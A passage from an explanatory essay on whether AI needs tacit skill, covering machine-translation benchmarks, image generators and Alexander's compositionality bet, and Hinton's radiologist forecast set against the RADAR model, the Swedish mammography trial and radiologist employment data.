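Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translations in ten. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had placed humans in the top group for seven of 11 pairs, though the languages and texts were different.

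The human translators were professionals, but nobody had checked their work as thoroughly as a publisher or a court would. Some raters were also unreliable. A researcher who reviewed 40 of the Serbian documents found that raters had missed invented words and marked correct passages as wrong. In the researcher's new ratings, Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the English but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2 per cent of the words in the human translation, about 3.5 per cent in Gemini's and 5.7 per cent in GemTrans's, a mid-ranked system that made many grammatical mistakes.

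Human translators did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed that year's WMT ratings for 16 language pairs, six of which included human work. Translations that people had written from scratch ranked first overall. Machine output that people had corrected ranked second or eighth, depending on how the researchers averaged the scores. Raters scored different passages for different systems, so the rankings are not a clean comparison.

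The change may reflect harder tests rather than worse machines. The organisers of the 2025 competition had subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", and *North Small Translate* (2026), by a team at the company Cohere, describes the 2024 test as mostly "solved" and the 2026 test as much harder. Many of the newer texts were automatic transcripts of videos or posts with screenshots, and raters judged the translations against the video or picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on the others. In one set of comparisons, human translators scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Machines may therefore have fallen short partly because they lacked information about the scene, rather than skill with words.

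Results also depend on what people measure. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that systems translating from English into Russian were more accurate than the human translation, but that the systems' ranking changed with the rating method. Automatic scores are even less reliable. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, then fell behind when people rated it, possibly because its makers had trained it on similar scores. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic judge that gave from-scratch human translations an average rank of 13.3, although human raters put them first. Machines have learnt to translate well without a dependable automatic score, which counts against the strictest version of the view that they need one.

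### Languages with little text

If machines learn translation from texts, they should do worst where texts are scarce, and mostly they do. Kocmi and colleagues called the translations into Maasai largely unusable. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak. Gemini's lead of 0.2 points in Maasai is meaningless, because a human translator scored below 10 on the same scale, which was therefore probably measuring something other than skill. The raters also agreed poorly with one another.

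Understanding a rare language is easier for machines than writing it. *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun* (2025) tested systems on Romansh, spoken in parts of Switzerland, and found that they translated it into German fairly well but struggled to translate from German into Romansh. A system translating into German can draw on a vast amount of German text.

Kanojia and colleagues found a related problem when they used automatic scores to choose the best of several machine translations. Of 3,277 chosen documents, about 145 were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Once the researchers penalised wrong languages, the translations they chose for Kazakh and Armenian came close to those of the best systems in the competition. Good translations had been among the candidates, but the automatic scores had ranked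 others higher.

The amount of text in a language does not fully explain how well AI translates into it. Japanese has plenty, yet the human translator won in 2025, while Gemini beat the human translator into Bhojpuri, an Indian language with far less. Written rules are still useful where text is very scarce. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a system for Northern Sámi built from dictionaries and translation rules.

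### The retreat to literature

People often say that literary translation will remain beyond machines even after they have mastered news and manuals. This claim is older than any success in machine translation. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), Bar-Hillel wrote that the translator of a novel needs imagination, knowledge of the author's life and culture, and preferably experience of living among people who speak the original language. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of real literature and was aiming at technical prose instead. By 1962 he had lost hope for technical prose too. His doubts about literature were therefore not a response to machines improving, but people who now say that only literature is beyond machines are defending what remains of a much broader claim.

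The 2025 WMT results are evidence against even that claim, but they don't clearly refute it. Literary text received the highest scores of any text type, with the best systems scoring about 98 into both Chinese and Japanese. But the English source was two chapters of amateur fiction from a fan website, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. They also warned that raters looking for errors may give high marks to a translation that loses the author's voice.

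In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2025), Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger compared published human translations with the output of nine systems and found that the result depended on how raters judged them. When raters marked errors, they rated nearly 60 per cent of the human translations no better than the machine ones. When raters picked the best and worst versions, they chose the human translation as best 80 to 100 per cent of the time. The machine versions were more literal and less varied.

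Minghao Wu and colleagues found the opposite with popular fiction. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* (final version 2025), a team of AI agents translated Chinese web novels, and readers who saw only the English preferred the agents' version to the human one. These readers could judge how enjoyable a chapter was, but they had no way to check its faithfulness to the Chinese. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and the WMT texts that Kanojia and colleagues analysed that year included no fiction.

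Current ratings may also miss one of a literary translator's main skills, keeping a long text consistent. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) made documents by mixing passages from different translations into Korean. Ten professional translators used the usual rating method to score these mixtures and documents by a single translator. The mixtures averaged 86.9 and the consistent documents 86.1. But when three raters compared the two kinds side by side, they correctly picked the one by a single translator 87.3 per cent of the time. Raters could notice the change of voice, but they had no way to record it under the usual method. This weakens claims, based on WMT scores, that machines match human translators on long texts, but it doesn't show that machines would do worse than humans on a better test.

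### Translators' jobs and pay

Many translators have less work even where readers can still tell their translations from a machine's. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where the use of Google Translate grew by one percentage point more, translators' employment grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that the country would otherwise have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs. That estimate depends on whether places that took up Google Translate faster were similar in other respects to places that took it up more slowly.

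The total number of US jobs for translators and interpreters still rose, from 58,400 in 2010 to about 75,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Median pay rose 37 per cent, from $43,300 to $59,440, but consumer prices rose about 44 per cent, so typical pay bought slightly less. The bureau expects employment to grow by only 2 per cent in the decade to 2034. Its figures combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech and often in person, so employment in written translation could have fallen even though the total rose.

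Translators report a sharper change. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. A client who needs to understand a contract may also accept a cheap machine translation, or pay a translator less to correct one, even if it is worse than a good translator's work.

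### A test for the remaining dispute

The dispute about ordinary prose in major languages is nearly over, but settling the one about literature requires comparing whole books. Researchers could choose 40 novels published after a model's training ended. For each novel, a professional literary translator and the model would separately translate it into the same language, and both translations would receive the same copy-editing. Bilingual literary translators would then read both without knowing which was which and vote for the better one.

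If the machine and the human translators were equally good, the machine would win between 14 and 26 of the 40 contests about 96 per cent of the time. A score of 13 or fewer would be good evidence that human translators were still better, and 27 or more would refute the claim that literature is beyond machines. A result in between would not rule out a modest advantage for either side. A second panel of ordinary readers could vote too, but everyone would have to agree beforehand which panel decides.

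## Can a machine make pictures without a trained hand?

Illustrators spend years training the hand as well as the eye. Few could explain exactly how hard they press a pencil or when they lift a brush, and Collins would class most of this knowledge as somatic. Translation requires little physical skill, so making pictures is a better test of whether a machine needs bodily practice to produce what a skilled illustrator can.

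### What people expected

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne counted creative intelligence among the main obstacles to automation. Two later papers suggest that this belief was common. *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025) describes creativity as an ability that people had until now considered specific to humans, and according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023), art had been far from anything one could automate. But both papers were written after machines had started making pictures, so they are weak evidence of what anyone had predicted.

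*Where Does the Human End?* (2026), a five-year study of Chinese digital painters, includes a statement recorded in 2022 from a game artist at a large company. The artist said that AI was fine for amateurs, but that the studio depended on "composition, mood, narrative consistency", which AI couldn't achieve. The claim named specific skills but gave no date or standard for testing it, and all three skills are matters of judgement rather than handwork.

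People who say that machines cannot make art may mean that the pictures fall short, or that art needs a human author who meant something by it. Experiments can test the first claim, but no picture, however good, would refute the second. The two are easily confused. For *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), Dinu, Mihail and colleagues asked twelve artists to supply three works each and grade ChatGPT's imitations of them. The artists found that the imitations lacked dimensionality, context and intention. They knew that a machine had made the images, so their complaint about intention may have had little to do with what they saw.

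### How a diffusion model learns

Many image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the freely available Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. They learn from an enormous number of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers that give the colour at each point. Training repeats three steps:

1. A program takes a captioned picture and adds random noise, like the static on an old television. Sometimes it adds a little and sometimes so much that the picture almost disappears.
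2. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates what noise the program added.
3. The program compares this estimate with the real noise and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error.

At each point, the noisy value *x* is

*x* = √*a* × *p* + √(1 − *a*) × *n*

where *p* is the original value, *n* is the random noise, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture survives. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *a* is 0.64 and *n* is −0.5. Then *x* is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.34. If the network estimates the noise as −0.4, its squared error is 0.01. Taking the estimated noise away gives (0.34 + 0.24) / 0.8, or about 0.73, which is fairly close to the original 0.8.

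The network cannot work out the noise from a single point, because a value of 0.34 might be a bright spot with dark noise or a dark spot with bright noise. It has to use the rest of the picture and the caption. If the caption mentions a fox in snow, the network does better once it has learnt how fur looks and where shadows fall.

To make a picture, the program starts with only noise and the user's caption. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and these two steps repeat, often dozens of times. The broad layout usually appears early and the fine detail late. The result is a new picture that fits the caption, since there was no picture under the noise to recover.

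An image model learns from finished pictures. Its training data don't include the pressure of the brush, the order of the strokes or the sketches that the artist threw away. The model can imitate thick brushwork because thick brushwork is visible, but it does not make strokes. Nobody had to record anything about illustrators, because the file of a finished picture contains everything that the buyer of a digital picture receives. The baker's apprentice did have to record what the baker responded to, since a photograph of a loaf captures very little of what the buyer gets.

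### Six fingers

Early models could paint convincing fur and candlelight but sometimes gave people six fingers. Hands take up little of most pictures, and fingers bend, overlap and disappear behind things. An extra finger changes few of the numbers that represent the image, so it adds little to the training error, although viewers notice it at once. Lettering is similarly difficult because one wrong stroke can spoil a word. Many models also received captions in chunks longer than a letter, which gave them little information about spelling. Models made mistakes with spatial relations because web captions tend to name the things in a picture without explaining how they are arranged.

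The models did badly at giving hands five fingers and spelling the words on signs, though anyone can say what the correct result is. They did well at making fur look soft, which painters find much harder to explain. A claim of tacit skill would lead us to expect the models to do worse at the fur.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus identified much the same problem. In 2022 Google's Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but all four of its published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut failed. A Google scientist then got the right picture by rewording the request. Marcus concluded in *Horse rides astronaut* that Imagen could draw the scene but had trouble connecting language to images. He thought the remedy was a system that works out a sentence's meaning from its parts and grammar, which he said "no one yet knows how to build".

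Developers used stronger language models to process the request, and trained on longer captions, many of them written by other models, that described where things were. They did not build in grammar in the way he had in mind. In *Can you spot an AI image?* (CBS News, 2026), an expert said that distorted fingers and similar signs had largely disappeared. In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. The model had also added a legible road sign that nobody had asked for.

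### Scott Alexander's bet

The best-documented forecast about these failures is a bet between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a reader called Vitor. Marcus was not part of the bet, though he is easily confused with Vitor because he and Alexander were arguing about the same subject at the time.

In June 2022 Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of DALL-E 2's problems with complicated requests. Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 lacked an "actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor's claim is about understanding rather than tacit skill, but it makes the same kind of inference, from what people need for a task to the conclusion that machines will not do it soon.

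Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that he expected image models to improve as language models had. Marcus had published questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, and when Alexander put nine of them to a version of its successor, it answered between five and seven correctly. Alexander granted that Marcus might still be right that such systems lacked real intelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the terms. On 1 June 2025 the best available image model would get ten tries at each of five requests:

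- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art

Alexander would win if the model got at least three of the five right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. The stake was $100, although Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, reported it as $3,000.

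| Date | Model | Requests met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed to have won his bet based on pictures made by Imagen, which showed robots instead of people because Imagen would not draw people. His readers protested. Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his staff judge the pictures, and they accepted only the one with the cat. Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. In 2025 Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

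People who expected progress could also be too confident about its speed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 85 forecasters who answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) collectively gave a 90 per cent chance that a model would win that year, as judged by Chen. No model did, and Surge AI found that DALL-E 3 still could not put a bell on a tail or a key in a beak.

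In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but disputed his claim that AI had mastered "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five requests had been public for three years, so they might have been in the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o four times for a stage with five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed each time. Alexander also reported a failure, on a request for a fox holding a basketball and a newspaper with a raven on its shoulder.

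Marcus was right that five requests cannot establish mastery, and the bet would have been better if the requests had been kept secret until the test. But memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Marcus also found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. He predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That prediction has a date, but it could lead to another argument over what counts as "easy".

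### Telling the pictures apart

In 2024 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. According to *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, about 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both by AI. Professional artists scored 66 per cent, and five people got 49 right. An artist friend of Alexander's who did well said that details in human pictures have a logic, whereas the ornaments on a gateway in one AI picture didn't look like anything, even a worn-down version of something.

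Later tests have mostly given lower scores. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six human paintings, each paired with a version of it by Stable Diffusion 3.5. The participants picked out the AI version 54.9 per cent of the time. In one pair, 67.4 per cent mistook the human painting for the AI version. More art education did not reliably help. Only the group with some training, not the one with the most, did significantly better than chance. The answers date from March 2025, and better generators have appeared since.

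Tests not confined to art show the same trend. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that American adults recognised images from early Midjourney models about 71 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for models released since 2025. Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also found 54 per cent, among 165 people shown deliberately difficult pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, found 62 per cent among more than 12,500 people. Scores may not keep falling, though. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) points out that people may learn new signs to look for as generators improve.

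In the tests with paintings, a person chose which machine pictures to show. Alexander left out submissions with misshapen hands, and Huang and colleagues generated several candidates for each painting and kept one. These tests therefore measured the combined performance of a model and a person who discarded its failures.

People can also like a machine's picture without mistaking it for a human's. When van Hees and colleagues showed 127 people pairs of paintings without saying who had made them, the participants preferred DALL-E 2's paintings to those by famous artists. A separate group of 137 identified the machine's paintings slightly more often than chance, and did best with the ones the first group had liked most.

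Authorship still matters to viewers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed Alexander's data and found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This was true of both machine-made and human-made pictures. They also cite experiments in which people liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it. A prediction that buyers would keep valuing human work could therefore be right even if no buyer could tell which work was human.

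### Illustrators' work

The first image generators seem to have had little effect on freelancers. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) compared image-related jobs in an online labour market with other jobs, before and after the first public text-to-image model, and found no clear change. It suggested that the models might not yet be powerful enough.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two later studies that found losses. Demirci and colleagues attributed a 17 per cent fall in postings for image-creation jobs to generative AI, and Hui and colleagues found significant falls in the employment and earnings of freelancers in artistic professions. High-quality freelancers also suffered losses. This weakens the argument that AI replaces beginners while experience protects everyone else, at least where clients can buy pictures one at a time.

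Artists describe similar pressure. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed about 360 professionals, and 61 per cent reported disruption to their employment or business. About 57 per cent said they had less bargaining power with clients and bosses, while 6 per cent said they had more. The figures are self-reported, and disruption could mean anything from losing one client to losing a career.

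Many of the artists and designers under pressure from AI use it themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing work. One designer said a logo that used to take three to five days now took at most 15 minutes. By 2025, a participant in *Where Does the Human End?* knew people in the industry whose offers had halved and who were supposed to make up the difference by using AI. Artists can lose income this way even if no machine works alone, because each designer produces more and clients pay less for each piece.

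### When somebody has to make the object

Some of the works that Dinu and colleagues gave ChatGPT were sculptures and installations, and it returned flat images of them. This may be part of why the artists felt that a sense of dimension was missing. A digital illustrator can deliver an image file, but a sculptor has to make a solid object, and generating a picture of a carved figure doesn't test whether the figure would stand up.

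Finished pictures are also much poorer training data for this kind of work. A photograph of an oil painting shows where the paint ended up, but not how wet the layer beneath was or how the brush bent, and a machine that paints has to respond to both. A carver feels the grain resist the blade, which photographs of carvings don't record. A machine doing this work therefore needs the bodily skill that an image model could ignore, and robot hands to exercise it.

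Machines can avoid some of this difficulty when people control the conditions they work in. A printer can put a generated picture on canvas, and a computer-controlled cutter can carve a digital model out of a uniform block. Customers who want something to hang in the hall may be happy with the print. But a restorer matching cracked paint on a 300-year-old panel can't control the conditions so easily.

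"Artistic skill" is too vague a term for a forecast. Suppose someone predicted in 2015 that machines would not be able to paint a good portrait by 2026. If they meant a portrait for a website, they were wrong. If they meant wet oil paint on canvas, applied by a machine that adjusts to the paint as it goes, the success of image generators doesn't show whether they were right. If they meant a portrait by a particular painter whom the sitter admires, no machine could supply one, but only because the sitter asked for that painter's work, so the claim predicted nothing about what machines can do.

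## Does reading scans as well as a radiologist replace the radiologist?

Critics of machine translation and image generation underestimated machines, but a famous forecast about radiology overestimated them. Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 one of the world's leading AI researchers said that machines would soon do this better and that nobody should train for the job.

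### Hinton's forecast

The researcher was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said in Toronto, at an event that Data Skeptic identifies as the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference. According to the transcript in *Is the singularity near*, he considered it beyond doubt that "within 5 years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", because it would gain far more experience. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed and that the argument seemed compelling.

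Radiologists learn largely from experience and cannot fully explain how they recognise a tumour. Some people claim that such tacit skill will protect a job, and economists in 2003 had counted medical diagnosis as non-routine. Hinton drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if experience is what counts, a machine that can study more scans than a doctor sees in a lifetime should outperform the doctor.

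Steve Lohr's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (New York Times, May 2025) reported that radiologists were still in high demand. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

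Gans separates Hinton's forecast that AI would take over the reading of scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was about Hinton's own field, but the advice depended on a good deal outside it. More experience of scans would help a machine only with reading them, so the 2025 restatement fits the forecast reasonably well but doesn't justify the advice, which makes sense only if radiologists do little else.

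| Question | What Hinton said or implied | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Deep learning reads scans better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021, except on some narrow tests; close to right for 2026 on some kinds of scan |
| Deployment | Hospitals rely on it instead of radiologists | Wrong: about half of US radiologists use AI, but as an aid |
| Employment | The existing radiologists are enough | Wrong: the US has about 10% more of them, and a shortage |

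Unlike most forecasters, Hinton gave dates and sounded nearly certain, but he didn't define "better than radiologists." It could mean better at finding one disease or at finding everything on a scan, and better than the average radiologist or than the best. A commenter on the forum page *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* takes the forecast to mean that radiologists should be completely replaceable by November 2026, legal requirements aside, which goes much further than what Hinton said about image analysis.

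### How people and machines learn to read scans

According to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), American radiologists often spend five or six years in residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that new doctors at a large Zhejiang University hospital read scans of the chest and other organs before they join the abdominal group, which they dread most because the organs crowd together. An experienced doctor there needs 20 to 30 minutes to read one abdominal CT scan, which is made up of hundreds of X-ray cross-sections.

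Until recently, machines mostly learnt one disease at a time. Doctors marked the disease on many scans, and engineers trained a model on them. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 model that learnt from more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. This is good evidence for Hinton's five-year date, but only for pneumonia, and a radiologist looking at the same X-ray also has to notice other problems, such as a broken rib.

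In September 2026 Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, and the Zhejiang hospital published a much broader model, RADAR, in the journal *Science*. It covers 146 findings in 18 parts of the abdomen. According to the abstract, the model learnt from more than 400,000 CT examinations and the doctors' reports on them, so nobody had to mark the scans. The reports describe what the radiologists saw, and the model learnt from them without an explanation of how the radiologists saw it.

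Earlier models that learned from reports had done badly on the abdomen, because small abnormalities were hard to detect among so much healthy tissue. 新智元 reports that one of the engineers, Zhang Jianpeng, often watched radiologists at work and saw that they check one organ at a time. RADAR therefore locates each organ and matches it with the part of the report that describes it. The engineers copied this habit, which anyone could describe, but left the model to learn from examples what a diseased liver looks like.

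Researchers test this skill on scans whose diagnosis they already know. Sensitivity is the share of diseased scans that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy scans that the reader clears. Flagging every scan would give perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so many studies also report the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A model that guesses would have an AUC of 0.5.

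RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on almost 40,000 examinations. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) describes a direct comparison with 26 radiologists, 11 of them senior, from 14 institutions, on scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, and the three who beat it were all senior. Radiologists usually also know a patient's symptoms, history and blood results, which a test using only images leaves out. For abdominal CT, the forecast as Hinton restated it had more or less come true shortly before his ten years were up.

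### Hard cases and overconfident chatbots

General-purpose models have been further from matching radiologists. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult cases from radiologists at several institutions, and two specialists chose 50 of them, each with one image and one clear diagnosis. Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models named the most specific diagnosis they could for each case, with half a mark for a partly correct answer. The radiologists averaged 83 per cent and the trainees 45 per cent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30 per cent, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 1 per cent.

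Two months later the same team gave the test to a newer Google model. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports a score of 51 per cent from one run, and an average of 57 per cent from three runs with longer reasoning. The test also favours people slightly, because a case could be included only if both specialists had encountered it in the previous five years. Diseases that radiologists rarely recognise were therefore unlikely to be included.

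The second version of the test has 200 cases, and readers must say how confident they are in each answer. A fully confident answer earns 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000 points. Two readers who each get 110 cases right with full confidence can still score very differently. If one answers the other 90 wrongly with full confidence, that reader scores 1,100 − 900 = 200 points. If the second says "I don't know" to 60 of the 90 and answers the other 30 wrongly with full confidence, the score is 1,100 − 300 = 800.

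The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives the 2026 results for 16 models. Gemini 3 Pro named the right diagnosis more often than any other model, and nearly as often as the radiologists. But the radiologists scored 988.7 points, while the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Knowing when to hand a case to somebody else may well be a tacit skill, but machines should be able to practise it because a confident wrong answer is easy to score.

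AI does better on easier tests. OwnYourAI, a company that summarises research, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3 per cent on Japan's radiology board exam, where newly certified radiologists scored between 65 and 83 per cent.

### Why scores fall at another hospital

Models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when used at a different hospital, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises Mousa's article. One reason is that a model may have learnt something about the first hospital instead of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model could learn to link the look of those images with pneumonia, and would score well on tests from that hospital. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, it would repeatedly raise false alarms. The melanoma detector misled by surgical ink had the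 same fault.

A model can also disappoint because the patients differ, even if it reads each scan just as well. Take a model with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

| | 200 patients have the disease | 20 patients have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

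Doctors at the second hospital would soon stop trusting it.

Recent models generalize better to new hospitals. RADAR's AUC averaged about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals, although each covered only some of the 146 findings. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) describes Merlin, another general model for abdominal CT, which outperformed similar automated tools. AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* reports that Merlin also maintained its performance on more than 44,000 scans from elsewhere. These results suggest that broad training can reduce the first problem. The second problem wouldn't show up in the AUC, which measures how well a model separates diseased scans from healthy ones, regardless of how rare the disease is.

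### The Swedish screening trial

A model can do well on stored scans and still fail to help patients. The best evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a two-group randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women.

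In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

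The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is a ratio of 0.88, but allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18. This whole range is below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the AI passed. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish the 12 per cent cut in AusDoc's headline.

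Radiologists with AI found more cancers at the screening itself, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Sensitivity follows from these figures:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 per cent. Gommers and colleagues report 73.8 per cent without AI, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

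Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light before the next screening, and a few might never have done any harm. The European experts think a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

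Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. It could hardly have cut more than half, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial shows that AI can replace the second reader in most cases, but it did not test screening without a radiologist. Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. Breast radiologists are in short supply, and Jessie Gommers suggests in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that they could use the time saved for their other clinical work.

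### More AI and more radiologists

Radiology has taken up AI faster than any other part of medicine. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of them were for radiology. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* lists typical uses such as deciding which scans are urgent, sharpening images and summarising reports.

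Helpful tools do not always save time in practice. In a test, radiologists took 30.7 per cent less time per case when they read scans with RADAR's prompts, and their sensitivity rose by about 10 per cent. But Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (May 2026) found that AI was not yet easing workloads in American hospitals, partly because the tools needed so much checking.

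The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, and its radiology staff grew from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

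Headcounts are an imperfect guide to demand, because the number of training places limits the number of radiologists. Pay and vacancies should respond sooner, and both suggest a shortage. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent from a year earlier. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

A student who ignored Hinton's prediction and began a radiology residency in 2016 would have finished at about the time he expected machines to take over, and would have had no trouble finding work. But a doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

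### Why radiologists kept their jobs

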